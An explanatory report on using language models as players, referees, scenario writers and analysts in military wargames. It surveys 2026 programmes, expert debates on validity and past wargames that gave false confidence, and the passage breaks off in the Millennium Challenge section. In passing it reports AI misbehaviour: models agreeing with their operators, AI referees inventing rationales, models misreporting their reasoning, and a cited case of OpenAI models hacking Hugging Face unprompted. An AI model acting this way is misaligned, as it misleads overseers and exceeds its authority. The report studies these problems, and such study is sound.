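# What the record of military wargaming says about trusting AI-driven strategic simulations

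## What a wargame is and what language models now do in one

A wargame is a structured game in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. Armies have used them since the early nineteenth century, when a Prussian lieutenant named von Reisswitz showed the chief of the general staff a game called *Kriegsspiel*. Staffs play them to train officers and to test plans before carrying them out. In the past few years, language models, which are AI systems trained on text that produce text in reply to instructions, have begun to choose moves, rule on what the moves achieve, write scenarios and summarise the record. How much of the resulting report a commander should believe depends a good deal on which of these tasks a model handled.

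### The parts of a wargame

Most wargames have two sides. Blue represents the sponsor, the office that asked for the game, and Red is the opposing side. A control team, called White in American practice, writes the scenario, keeps the clock, hands out information and speaks for anyone no team represents, such as an ally or a head of government. The referee, also called the adjudicator or umpire, is the person, rulebook or model that decides what each move achieves. *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming* (Heckmann, 2026) quotes the Air Force official Thomas Lawhead describing the usual method as "a bunch of dudes and dudettes sitting around a table after each move", working out who won and which forces are left.

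Play in a wargame proceeds in turns. The US Army War College runs a teaching game called Pacific Strategy, which Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield (2025) describe in War Room, the college's online journal. In the scenario, Taiwan declares independence and China moves towards invasion. The first day of play covers a six-month crisis in which both sides try to improve their positions for war.

At the start of each turn, the faculty issue an intelligence report and orders from higher headquarters, which they generate with a language model and then review and edit. Each team then has an hour to plan its reconnaissance. The faculty reveal the enemy units that this reconnaissance would have found, so each team's map shows its own forces and whatever it could realistically have spotted. Next, each team briefs the faculty for thirty minutes and submits a written plan, usually five to ten pages, with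 a map of the movements it wants. The referees compare the two plans, identify where they conflict, and decide what happens. They update the map, announce the main results immediately, and deliver a detailed report thirty to sixty minutes later. The next turn starts from the new position.

Later turns cover less time, down to 72 hours of fighting split between two turns. In one, the referees reported that the Chinese team had lost about 70 per cent of two amphibious brigades on Taiwan's southern coast, while a weakened force held part of a beachhead at Taichung in the north. The Chinese team had to continue from that position. The game ends with a discussion of the previous days' events, in which players can explain the reasons for their moves, which the moves alone do not show.

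### What is and is not a wargame

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion of a scenario, usually without an opponent who plays to win. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day exercise at the Pentagon in April 2026 with outside moderators. In a live exercise, real units move real equipment. Prince, in *Preparing Airmen for War*, describes an Air Force series of seven such exercises across a million square miles. A computer combat model has no players once it is running. The most important one for this report is AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling, a US government program that calculates the results of engagements from the physics of the weapons and sensors.

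The line between a wargame and a combat model is not always clear. Chretien (2026), in *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?*, used AI-assisted coding to turn a board game about supplying an army into a program, then ran it 1,000 times with chance events varying between runs (a Monte Carlo simulation). No one makes decisions during a run, and the code has to contain the players' choices in advance, so the result is closer to a combat model than to a wargame.

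Official usage is also loose. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) calls US Indo-Pacific Command's Pacific Sentry event a wargaming exercise in the headline and a tabletop exercise in the text, and adds that staff "square off against a simulated enemy". A reader needs to know whether that enemy could have won, and can't learn this from either label.

A wargame's purpose matters as much as its form. Teaching games are meant to give players practice, exploratory games to find problems and options nobody had identified beforehand, and analytic games to answer a question, often through repeated play under controlled conditions. Pacific Strategy is a teaching game, and its referees sometimes adjusted outcomes so that students would have to deal with a particular problem, such as recovering a disabled ship. Such adjustments are good teaching, but they would make an analytic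 game's answer unreliable.

### Validity and usefulness

In October 2017 the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defence analysts, brought together seventeen experienced wargamers to say what makes a game valid and what makes it useful. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports their criteria for each separately. For a game to be valid, the sponsor's objectives must suit a game and drive its design, the players must play it as designed, and the analysis and reporting must be honest and complete. For it to be useful, stakeholders must act on what they learned from the game, with an observable effect on national security, and the participants must gain something. The group noted that usefulness can be negative.

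So a sound game whose report nobody reads is valid but useless. The group worried more about a game that appears valid and leads the decision maker into a bad decision, which it proposed as the true opposite of a valid and useful game. As one safeguard, it said that an event should not be called a wargame unless Blue can lose.

The group called its own definitions "necessary but insufficient". They concern how people design, run and report a game, so a team could meet every condition and still use a wrong figure for the range of Red's missiles. For a decision-maker, validity has to mean how far a game supports the particular conclusion they draw from it. The same game may give good support to the conclusion that a plan depends on a single port and almost none to the conclusion that the plan succeeds six times in ten.

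### Who decides what a move achieves

Reisswitz's game used rigid refereeing, in which the referee used rules, tables and dice to determine the result of every move. According to the War Room article, the game met resistance because its rules were so burdensome. Other Prussian officers responded with "Free Kriegsspiel", in which an experienced director decided the outcome by judgement. Free refereeing is quick and can handle moves that tables don't cover, but it needs a good director, and contemporaries complained that "there is no one here who understands how to conduct it rightly!" In semi-rigid refereeing, the referee consults tables for what they cover, such as combat losses, but may overrule them or fill the gaps by judgement.

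In a matrix game, the players supply the grounds for the ruling. A player states an action, its intended effect, and reasons it would work. Suppose Blue announces that its navy will escort a convoy through a blockade and that Red will let it pass, because Red has so far avoided firing on warships and a neutral state has ships in the convoy. The other players then give reasons it would fail. In a common version, Blue rolls two dice, adds one for each strong argument in favour, subtracts one for each strong argument against, and succeeds on a total of seven or more. If the arguments are evenly balanced, Blue succeeds 58 per cent of the time. One net strong argument in favour raises that to 72 per cent, and one against lowers it to 42 per cent. Whoever decides which arguments count as strong therefore has a large influence on the result.

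Matrix games and freely refereed games consist almost entirely of talk and writing, so language models could be added to them quickly, whereas earlier game-playing software needed a fixed list of legal moves.

### Four jobs for a language model

The first job a language model can do in a wargame is to act as a player. A program gives the model a role (Red's defence minister, say), the situation and the moves so far, and the model writes what its side does next. It can play against humans or other AI players, or advise a human team.

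A model can also referee a game, alone or as an aid to human referees. At the War College, the faculty loaded both teams' plans and the scenario book into a commercial chatbot, told it to prefer that material to the internet, and asked it to find the points of tension and recommend an outcome. They gave it no criteria for deciding on this first trial, so it came up with three of its own: risk against decisiveness, how well a plan combined the different domains of warfare, and how well it engaged allies. The faculty thought these generally mirrored the curriculum. Humans decided the outcomes of large battles and had the model estimate the losses. They also had to edit out occasional fabrications.

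As scenario writer, a model drafts the background story and the "injects", the new events that the control team introduces during play. As analyst, it logs what players say and do, looks for patterns and drafts the report. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an essay by a working wargamer, reports that using models for all four jobs has gone from demonstration to fairly normal practice in about a year, and calls the models' Red play "decent (not perfect)".

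Language models that play wargames differ from systems that learn a game through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Such a system plays the same game many times and shifts towards whatever raises its score. It needs fixed rules and a clear measure of winning, and it can become very hard to beat. Developers use reinforcement learning on language models too, but a language model in a crisis game has usually not practised that game. It draws on what it learned from text about how leaders and officers behave. In October 2026, Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* listed a story about an AI that had beaten top war game rivals after fewer practice games. Such a win is evidence of skill under one game's rules but only weak evidence of what a real government would do. Whether language models are a better guide to that is disputed.

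### What is in use in 2026

Snow Globe is the clearest example, because it covers all four jobs. Daniel Hogan and Andrea Brennen of IQT Labs, part of a non-profit investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, released it as open-source software in 2024 with a paper called *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*. It plays text-based games, and the user can assign each stage, from preparing the scenario to analysing the finished game, to a model, a human or both. The paper presents two case studies, a tabletop exercise about an AI incident and a political game about an international crisis. These show that the software works, but they do not test whether its crises unfold as real ones would.

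The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a large research contractor to the US military, announced its GenWar Lab in October 2025 and expected to open a dedicated facility in 2026. According to Johns Hopkins APL (2025), one tool, GenWar TTX, supplies AI agents that act as advisers and adversary leaders, and could run "potentially hundreds of wargames in a matter of days". In a second tool, GenWar Sim, players describe a move in ordinary language and the language model translates it into commands for AFSIM, a conventional combat model whose physics then decides the result.

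In Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025), the laboratory's head, Kevin Mather, says of the AI players that "we won't remotely claim that they're making optimal decisions" and speaks of "70% to 80% solutions". He is using the percentages loosely, and the article gives no measurement to support them. In the same article, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that most commonly used models have not been benchmarked enough on strategy and statecraft. Neither the laboratory's announcement nor its programme page, *Generative Wargaming*, reports a validation study.

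WarMatrix, the US Air Force's system, is the largest of these programmes with a public record of use. The service first used it in GE 26, a two-week game that ended on 27 March 2026 and involved more than 150 people. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) reports that players completed more than six 24-hour moves and that the game produced insights for the Secretary of the Air Force on future concepts and force design.

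The sources are not entirely clear about who refereed it. The same account says that the system keeps human judgement central to adjudication, but two months earlier Lawhead had said in Heckmann's report that "instead of humans doing it, we can do it virtually". The U.S. Air Force's slides, *WarMatrix*, claim "100% Engagement Adjudication" with outcomes from the combat model AFSIM. Most likely, AFSIM settles individual engagements and people judge the wider campaign. The slides assign language models to research, planning and analysis, and list reinforcement learning as a separate component. AI players seem to come later. The development roadmap lists "User vs AI", and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* reports that the service has asked industry for agents that can play each other, play humans or join a human team.

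The published results for WarMatrix concern speed. The slides claim that it cuts the time needed to develop a wargame or an operations plan by 70 to 80 per cent. They say a game previously took 12 to 18 months, but Lawhead put it at six months to a year, so the size of the saving depends on which baseline is used. In August 2026 the software firm Code Metal won an $80 million contract to develop the system further, after $17 million for the first usable version, as Fore (2026) reports in *Code Metal lands $80 million Pentagon deal to modernize military wargaming*. Code Metal (2026) says it can prove mathematically that a model behaves the same after conversion as before. That assurance is real but covers only the conversion, so a model that overrates a missile will still overrate it by the same amount afterwards. The Air Force's account of GE 26 does not compare the game's outcomes with past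 events, rival models or expert judgement.

There is little to assess about Ender's Foundry, one of seven priority projects in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, issued in January. The department's website gives it a single sentence, about accelerating AI-enabled simulation and the "feedback loops" between simulation, development and operations. The sentence does not specify whether the AI will play, referee or do something else, and it does not mention validation.

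Thunderforge is primarily a planning system, with wargaming as a secondary function. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, gave Scale AI the contract in March 2025. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reports that the military wanted software that summarises information, drafts plans, performs "automated wargaming of courses of action" and compares their risks. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an extract from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes several agents that criticise a war plan from different military angles and point out weaknesses its human authors missed. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of this in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. The AI therefore acts partly as an adviser and partly as an analyst, and automated play is a further aim.

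Unlike the other programmes, Thunderforge has a reported test with a control group. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an item in the trade outlet Breaking Defense, a defence research organisation found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with output at least as good as that of the control groups. The item does not name the organisation, and it promotes an eBook by Scale AI. Mission analysis is an early step of military planning, in which staff work out what their orders require. Wargaming comes later, once there are courses of action to compare, so the test did not cover it. The sponsored page for the eBook, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, makes the broader claim of a 36 per cent cut in "strategic and operational planning time".

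## Three views on how far AI-driven wargames can be trusted

The organisations behind GenWar, WarMatrix and Thunderforge have published claims about speed, but no test of whether their games' conclusions hold. Without such tests, the debate over how far to trust AI-driven wargames has largely been about what a wargame is for. Some researchers think these games can become a real tool for strategic analysis. Others think a wargame is a way of studying human judgement, so a game between models is hardly a wargame. A third position, compatible with either, is that nobody should use such games for real decisions until someone has shown, in writing and with evidence, that relying on them is safe.

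### An instrument of strategic analysis

The practical case for AI starts with how little evidence a human wargame produces. Preparation takes months, and Turn Zero reports that a game is usually run only once or twice, with a single group of players. A plan with an even chance of failing in each game will succeed in both of two games one time in four, and the planners will have no way of knowing that they were lucky.

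*It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that a single expensive game is often "too big to fail". It also says that design teams spend countless hours on the starting conditions and tend to choose the worst terrain and the most frightening enemy, which biases the players towards war before play begins. Cheaper games would let a team try several starting points. *Turn Zero* goes further and proposes that software play a scenario thousands of times before people do, varying the opening position, Red's behaviour and the dice rolls. The human game could then concentrate on situations where the outcome seems to depend on a player's decision.

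Nuclear strategists have almost no evidence to draw on, because no two states have fought a nuclear war. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay published by the London defence institute RUSI, argues that simulating many scenarios can expose weak assumptions in ideas such as escalation dominance, the ability to prevail at every level of violence. The essay maintains that humans should make nuclear decisions, but that refusing to use AI for analysis is also risky, because analysts would then rely on "narrower evidence and smaller samples".

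In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London argues that AI simulation can do a great deal for strategic analysis, provided that researchers first calibrate it against what they already know about how people reason. For a crisis game, that means putting AI players into situations where researchers already know how people behave, measuring how far the models depart from that behavior, and correcting for the difference or at least recording it.

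Payne had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, two at a time. Each turn, a model had to assess the situation and its own abilities, forecast the opponent's next move, and then decide. It chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, and the two could differ. Both sides moved at once. The record therefore shows a bluff as a gap between signal and action, and a misjudgement as a gap between the forecast and what the opponent did. This let Payne compare the models' play with patterns that theorists have described in human crises, such as Thomas Schelling's account of how leaders make threats believable by limiting their own options, or Robert Jervis's account of how they misread each other. Payne reports a partial match, in which the models showed commitment and misperception but no taboo on nuclear use.

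Comparing a model's behaviour with the theory has a weakness, because the training text also includes Schelling and Jervis. A model may limit its own options because pressure leads decision-makers to do so, or because it was trained on Schelling's work, and agreement with the theory can't distinguish between these explanations. A better check would use human decisions that are not in the training text, such as those recorded in unpublished games.

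Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, favour controlled experiments. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they say that most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed did not adequately quantify statistical significance, account for bias or run enough baseline games. They attribute this to the difficulty of experimenting with human players rather than to the designers. Players have different backgrounds and good and bad days, and they are more inclined to act in a game than in reality. Separating these influences would take more games than any budget covers. With an AI player, the experimenter writes the background, can change one sentence of it while keeping everything else the same, and can play "hundreds of iterations in hours rather than dozens over months".

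They acknowledge that AI players make things up with confidence, react to small changes of wording, misreport their own reasoning and struggle with long-term memory. They would judge AI players against human players, who have faults of their own. The difference that worries them most is that averaging over many human players removes some of their quirks, but every copy of a model has the same bias. They compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. To detect the bias, an experimenter has to calibrate the model against something outside it. Varying the model, the vendor and the instructions also helps, by showing which dispositions belong to one model only.

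Their programme has three studies. The first would keep the model version and scenario fixed while varying whether players write their own moves or pick from a menu, and whether they are given a goal or set their own. If nuclear use rises when players are given a goal, with or without a menu, then earlier reports of warlike models reflected the game's design more than the models. League and Dawson suspect this because, in their few runs, the AI players found ways out of the crisis until Red received an explicit objective. The second study would alter historical scenarios step by step to find the point at which a model stops repeating what happened and starts responding to the altered situation. The third would run the same tests on many models to show whether the findings hold for language models in general or only for particular versions.

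According to an earlier essay in War on the Rocks, which criticises enthusiasts for algorithmic refereeing, more apparatus doesn't by itself make a game more rigorous. League and Dawson could agree, since the rigour they want comes from controls and baselines. Their harder problem is that nobody has data on how leaders behave at the top of the escalation ladder, so models can't be calibrated where it matters most. They concede this and suggest three partial substitutes. The first is to compare models with mathematically optimal play, which shows how well they play but not whether they act as a government would. The second is to use historical crises, but the models' training text already covers these. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the state of the game world. The third is to compare models with human players, which shows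 only whether they behave like people in games. After all these tests, an analyst would know an AI player's habits well but still not know how closely they match a real cabinet's.

### A study of human judgement

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, have a different idea of what a wargame produces. Their paper *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) describes wargames as structured settings for drawing out human judgement under uncertainty and competitive pressure. Players bring professional beliefs, institutional knowledge and attitudes to risk that they might never express in an interview. The game makes them act on these, and the discussion afterwards lets them explain why. Panda and Reddie value findings about process, such as which intelligence a player discounted or whether working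 in a team made players more or less aggressive.

Panda and Reddie argue that a game played entirely by models rests on a category error, because it treats wargaming as a search for the best move when the point is to study how people think. Such a game yields data about language models. They don't object to collecting that data, and they praise Payne's design, but they object to treating the data as evidence about a crisis between governments run by humans. They cite Payne as agreeing with them, though Payne's newsletter post on the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), lists human reasoning among the things such games can teach about. They add that nobody can explain well why a given model behaves as it does, so the model's account of its own behavior can't replace a debrief.

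Brewer and Blair argued in 1979 that computer simulation of crisis decisions could mislead policymakers because it can't capture the complexity of real crises, according to the literature review in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024). Panda and Reddie add a reason specific to language models. The literature on nuclear strategy contains a lot about threats, commitment and resolve, but little about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires adversaries to believe the threat, and officials' private doubts are seldom published. A model trained on this public record would learn to portray leaders as more resolute than they may be. Panda and Reddie present this explanation as plausible but not demonstrated, and suggest that strategists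 write more about restraint, partly to benefit future models.

The charge of category error is weaker than it first seems, because human players are substitutes too. When an American colonel plays a Chinese general, the game records the colonel's judgement. Wargamers accept the substitution because they think the behaviour is close enough. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach argues that human games show "the messy, human part of strategic judgment" and says scholars have found that they reflect real behaviour better than surveys or interviews do, because choices in a game have consequences. The same reasoning would support using an AI player if someone measured how closely its behaviour resembled real behaviour and found the resemblance close enough. When a game is meant to represent human behaviour, the disagreement is therefore about evidence, which currently favours human players.

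League and Dawson reply with a wider definition of wargaming. They would replace "human" with "decision-maker" in Panda and Reddie's phrase "a method for studying human cognition under strategic conditions". They ask whether a wargame would stop being one if Lieutenant Commander Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, played in it. They accept that games between models are much better evidence about models than about how humans would fight. But if governments come to take advice from models in a crisis, analysts need to know what advice the models tend to give, and data about models is the right data for that question.

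Games that mix human and AI players fall between the two positions. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game, described in its report *Playing the Adversary* (2026), in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-run Russia in an invented Arctic crisis. The institute used an off-the-shelf system with a little extra prompting and a set of weights meant to reflect Russian priorities, institutions and limits on escalation. The attachés' decisions are clearly human data, but they were responses to this AI opponent, so any lesson about how NATO would handle Moscow depends on how much the AI's Russia resembles the real one. The institute ran the game to test the AI adversary and was careful not to grade the attachés.

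Margo Cohen's *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026) takes the human-centred view furthest. Cohen doubts that language models will ever conduct a matrix game, in which players argue for their moves, as a professional does. In Cohen's experience, good designers treat a game as expensive, one-time research whose ending may matter less than what happens along the way. Human players hold grudges against the facilitator, prefer some fellow players to others, and forget things, and even the best informed know less than a model. They play for survival, while a model works towards whatever end goal it has. Cohen also doubts that a model would keep a secret, and cites a recent case in which OpenAI models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone directing them to.

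Engineering could address some of this. In Payne's simulation, a model's memory of its opponent's moves faded over time, except for dramatic betrayals, which stayed vivid, so the model could forget and hold something close to a grudge. Cohen's point still holds in a narrower form, as a calibration problem like the others. It is unclear what people forget in a crisis and how accurately they recall the rest, so nobody can say that Payne's rate of fading is the right one. The doubt about secrecy is a separate matter, because it concerns whether to allow a model in a wargame at all. Tests for leaks could settle it without showing how human the model's decisions are.

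Panda and Reddie would still use language models extensively, as "architects and facilitators" of games that people play. Before the game, a model can write the background story and the injects, prepare answers to likely requests for information from players, and check the scenario for inconsistencies that players would dispute. During play, it can help a human team think through the adversary's likely responses, or help the control team judge quickly whether an unusual move is plausible. Afterwards, it can search hundreds of pages of notes and flag the moments where a player's stated reasons did not match their decisions, and humans would then interpret those findings.

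They say that none of this requires a model to simulate human strategic judgement. That is true of the notes and the background story, but doubtful for the jobs during play. To list an adversary's likely responses, a model needs some picture of how that adversary decides. If that picture is too warlike, the human team will plan against a more warlike enemy than the real one. A model's bias does less damage when it advises than when it plays, because people can overrule its advice, but only if they notice the bias.

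### No influence on decisions without a safety case

Glenn Matlin of the Georgia Institute of Technology argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026) that no wargame involving language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence that outsiders can check, that the game is safe enough for the stated use. Matlin thinks open-ended games should be used today to stress-test the models that might one day influence decisions. The safety-case requirement is broad enough to cover WarMatrix, even if language models only help with the research and analysis there.

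A year earlier, in *Shall We Play a Game?* (2025), Matlin, Mark Riedl and colleagues wrote that AI systems were "rapidly approaching human-expert capability for strategic planning" and would one day surpass it, so low expectations of AI are not the reason. They reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and sorted the games by how much freedom the players have and how much the referee has. In chess, rules bind both. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in their own words, but fixed rules settle the moves. In a matrix game or a seminar game, players may propose anything they can describe, and the referee may rule anything at all. Language models have the most to offer in these open-ended games, but the paper also sees the most danger there, above all when AI systems act as both players and referee. "Model language determines both what an actor attempts and what becomes simulated reality,"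 as Matlin puts it. A chess program rejects an illegal move, but in an open-ended game an AI referee can respond to a player's plausible-sounding mistake with one of its own, and the result is recorded as an event.

Matlin names five ways for such games to fail. The examples here are invented.

Decision laundering makes a preference look like a finding. Suppose a chief of plans wants to base a brigade on a forward island. The staff play the plan 200 times with AI players, and it succeeds in 62 games. Somebody remarks that Red seems reckless, so the staff add the word "cautious" to Red's instructions and play another 200 games. This time the plan succeeds in 140. The minister hears that the plan succeeded in 70 per cent of simulated campaigns. No one has lied, and Red may really be cautious, but the minister has been given a judgement about Red as if it were a result, and the chief no longer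 has to defend it. Matlin and colleagues had already warned that people can exploit a model's sensitivity to its instructions to get the outcome they want, and that models tend to agree with their operators.

Adjudication opacity means that nobody can tell why a move succeeded or failed. For example, Blue tries to jam the radars around a port. The AI referee rules that the attempt fails because Red's crews had trained for it, and writes a persuasive paragraph about training that appears nowhere in the scenario. Asked to rule again, it lets the jamming work and writes an equally persuasive paragraph about ageing equipment. A human referee may be just as arbitrary, but players can question one at the debrief, and they can look up a combat table. A model's explanation, however, may not describe what produced the ruling. The War College trial in War Room had a mild version of this problem because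 the model picked its own criteria, but the faculty could see them and overrule the advice.

Role collapse occurs when a model stops playing its assigned character. For example, one model might play Red's whole cabinet, including a general who wants war and a finance minister who fears sanctions. By the sixth turn, both are recommending dialogue in nearly the same words, and Red offers Blue a compromise. Blue's analysts conclude that firmness splits the Red leadership, but the model has only drifted back to its usual manner. According to the 2025 review, developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, which makes it hard for them to keep playing an adversary who is none of these.

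Escalation through adjudication happens when the referee introduces the event that starts a war. For example, Blue orders two patrol boats to follow a Red tanker from five miles away, and Red orders the tanker to hold its course. The AI referee, filling in the story, writes that a nervous Red escort opened fire and killed twelve sailors. Each side then responds in proportion, and within three turns they are exchanging missiles. Both sets of players made restrained choices throughout, so their orders alone don't explain how the war began, but an analyst who reads only the final position will report that AI players are aggressive.

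The last of the five, failure of strategic imagination, does not show up in the record. Suppose an island's fuel arrives in tankers insured by three foreign companies. Red could close the port without moving a ship, by frightening the insurers. But in a thousand games, the AI playing Red only blockades, bombards or invades, because that is what the side with the bigger navy does in most of the text it learned from. After so many games, the staff believe they have seen everything. The referee can fail in the same way if a human player thinks of the insurers and the model rules the idea implausible. League and Dawson hope AI players will find strategies no human would try, but their France always marched on Russia, which looks more like what Matlin fears.

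Benchmarks, which score models on fixed sets of tasks, do not catch failures like these, several of which arise from the way a game's parts interact. A stress test can catch some of them, since a single game is enough to show that a model can advise a needless strike. But the model might still advise one after behaving well in a hundred games. Matlin therefore accepts using open-ended games to find faults in models but denies that the games are themselves a safety case. Even finding faults requires some realism. If League and Dawson are right that the goal written into a game can produce the escalation, a stress test may reveal behavior that the model would show only in that game.

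A defender of AI-driven games can fairly ask why they should meet a standard that armed forces have not demanded of human games. Human staffs also use games to legitimize decisions they have already made, and human referees can be arbitrary. League and Dawson's rule, that AI should be compared with human play, would be easier to meet than Matlin's. There are two reasons to hold AI games to a higher standard than human ones. A human game produces one or two results that everyone recognizes as anecdotes, whereas ten thousand AI games produce a percentage, which looks like a measurement. And a flaw in one widely used model would affect every headquarters that used it, whereas human referees at least make different mistakes. How much higher the standard is should depend on the use. Few people would want an audited argument behind a list of questions for a planning meeting, and the phrase "inform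 planning" is broad enough to include such a list.

### Where the views part

The three views differ on several factual questions. The oldest is whether wargames have any predictive value. If good human games have seldom revealed dangers that later occurred, a perfect imitation of human players would have the same weakness, and Cohen would be right to look for the value in the process. If some games did give accurate warnings, AI-driven games should be held to the standard of whatever those games had in common.

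Payne's calibration depends on measuring how closely language models' decisions match people's. A close match would considerably weaken Panda and Reddie's objection, but it would have to hold for the spread of decisions as well as the average, since the one reckless player in twenty may matter most.

People also disagree about what drives the models' choices. Payne points to the models themselves and how developers train them, Panda and Reddie to the training text, and League and Dawson to the goals written into the game. The cause matters because a designer can quickly rewrite a goal, but changing the scenario won't correct what a model learned from decades of writing about deterrence.

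How much the referee decides matters to people who hold any of the three views, and two of the five failures Matlin identifies are solely about this. If the same orders lead to peace under one referee and war under another, research on AI players has been studying the wrong part of the game.

Turn Zero expects a great deal from running a wargame more times. League and Dawson also want more runs, but they caution that repetition doesn't remove a bias built into the game. It is still unclear which conclusions become more accurate with repetition and which only look more precise.

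The last question is whether anyone can validate a simulation of an event that has never happened. League and Dawson think a set of imperfect comparisons can partly do so. Matlin's rule depends on the existence of evidence good enough for an auditor. If no such evidence exists for nuclear crises, requiring a safety case amounts to banning the use of these games to prepare for them.

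## Wargames that gave false confidence

Critics of wargaming usually cite the Japanese games before the battle of Midway, the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, and a game that Russian generals played months before Russia lost an army in East Prussia. According to the records, the game itself was sometimes wrong, although in the popular versions each game revealed a danger that someone in authority dismissed. A better simulation might have helped where the game was wrong, but it would have made no difference where somebody threw out a sound result.

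### The Japanese games before Midway

By the spring of 1942 Japan controlled most of the western Pacific but had not caught the American aircraft carriers. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, the Japanese fleet commander, wanted to seize Midway, a small American atoll, and sink the carriers when they came to defend it. From 1 to 4 May his senior commanders played through the plan aboard the battleship *Yamato*, in theory to find flaws while they could still correct them. Yamamoto's chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, ran the games as chief umpire, so he was judging his own commander's plan. The name of the officer who played the Americans is lost.

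The best-known episode came soon after the American side spotted the Japanese carriers. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!*, by the curator Rob Doane, recounts how the American player sent land-based bombers from Midway to attack them. An umpire rolled two dice and got nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, so only the *Kaga* sank, and it was back for a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji. A month later, in the actual battle, American aircraft destroyed both ships and the other two carriers that Japan had sent to Midway.

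The story comes from Fuchida Mitsuo, who led the air attack on Pearl Harbor and commanded the *Akagi*'s air group at the time of the games. He attended all four days and published his account in 1951, in a book that criticized the Japanese high command. No official record of the games survives. Historians have found several false claims in Fuchida's writing. He wrote that Japanese aircraft were minutes from take-off when the American dive bombers arrived, though they were still in their hangars, and he falsely claimed to have been at the Japanese surrender aboard the USS *Missouri*.

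Doane says that no other account corroborates the dice story. Matthew Hanson (2016), in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, points out that Fuchida's co-author, Okumiya Masatake, was one of the umpires. Two participants therefore put their names to the account, but it is still a single book, and Hanson calls Okumiya "hardly an impartial" voice. Hanson adds that most of Fuchida's alleged errors concern the battle rather than the game. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, the historians who accuse Fuchida of misrepresenting the battle, share his low opinion of the games, which they call "four days of scripted silliness".

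Even if the dice story is true in every detail, Ugaki's three hits were closer to the real result than the umpire's nine. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of 600-pound bombs at the carriers from high altitude and hit nothing, because high-altitude bombers of that period could not hit a warship manoeuvring at speed. Ugaki may have had a poor reason for his ruling, since he reportedly thought the Americans would not be so aggressive. The harm was that the discussion apparently ended there. If the staff had taken the nine hits seriously, they could have asked what would happen if the carriers faced a more effective kind of attack, such as dive bombing.

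The plan's assumption about the American fleet did more damage. As Hanson describes it, the planners expected that fleet to be at Pearl Harbor, to stay there until the attack on Midway began, and to need three days to arrive. In a game that kept to this timetable, only aircraft based on Midway could reach the Japanese carriers in the opening days. According to the familiar account, someone asked what the carrier force would do if an American fleet appeared on its flank while its aircraft were bombing the island, and a staff officer gave a vague reply. The evidence for that exchange is the same kind of recollection as the evidence for the dice. The assumption about the fleet is much better documented, because it was part of the operation's plan. It was false because American codebreakers had learned of the attack, and three American carriers were waiting north-east of Midway. Yamamoto's battleships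 were about a day's sail behind his carriers, too far to help them.

The games led to no change that might have saved the carriers. Fuchida recalled that every operation in them, up to an assault on Hawaii, went off without the slightest difficulty. Yet the same staff had accepted an unwelcome result in February, when an attack on the British in India that Ugaki himself favoured went poorly in its games and the idea faded. Those games had raised worries about finding the enemy fleet and about the exposure of Japanese ships to air attack, and both applied equally to Midway. But the argument over Yamamoto's plan had ended by May, after American bombers flying from a carrier struck Japan on 18 April and the army dropped its objections.

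The Midway games were therefore flawed even apart from Ugaki's ruling on the dice. They overrated high-altitude bombing and, as far as anyone can tell, never seriously tested the early arrival of American carriers. Even if Ugaki had accepted all nine hits, the staff would not have learned where the American fleet was.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Much better records exist for Millennium Challenge, the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted. Congress required it, and it cost about $250 million. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, preparation took more than two years, and over 13,500 personnel took part from 25 locations in July and August 2002. Live and simulated units operated in the same scenario. The command wanted to know whether a joint task force could carry out "rapid decisive operations" within the decade. In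 such operations, a force would use superior information to find and strike the few things an enemy's war effort depended on, and win before the enemy could adapt.

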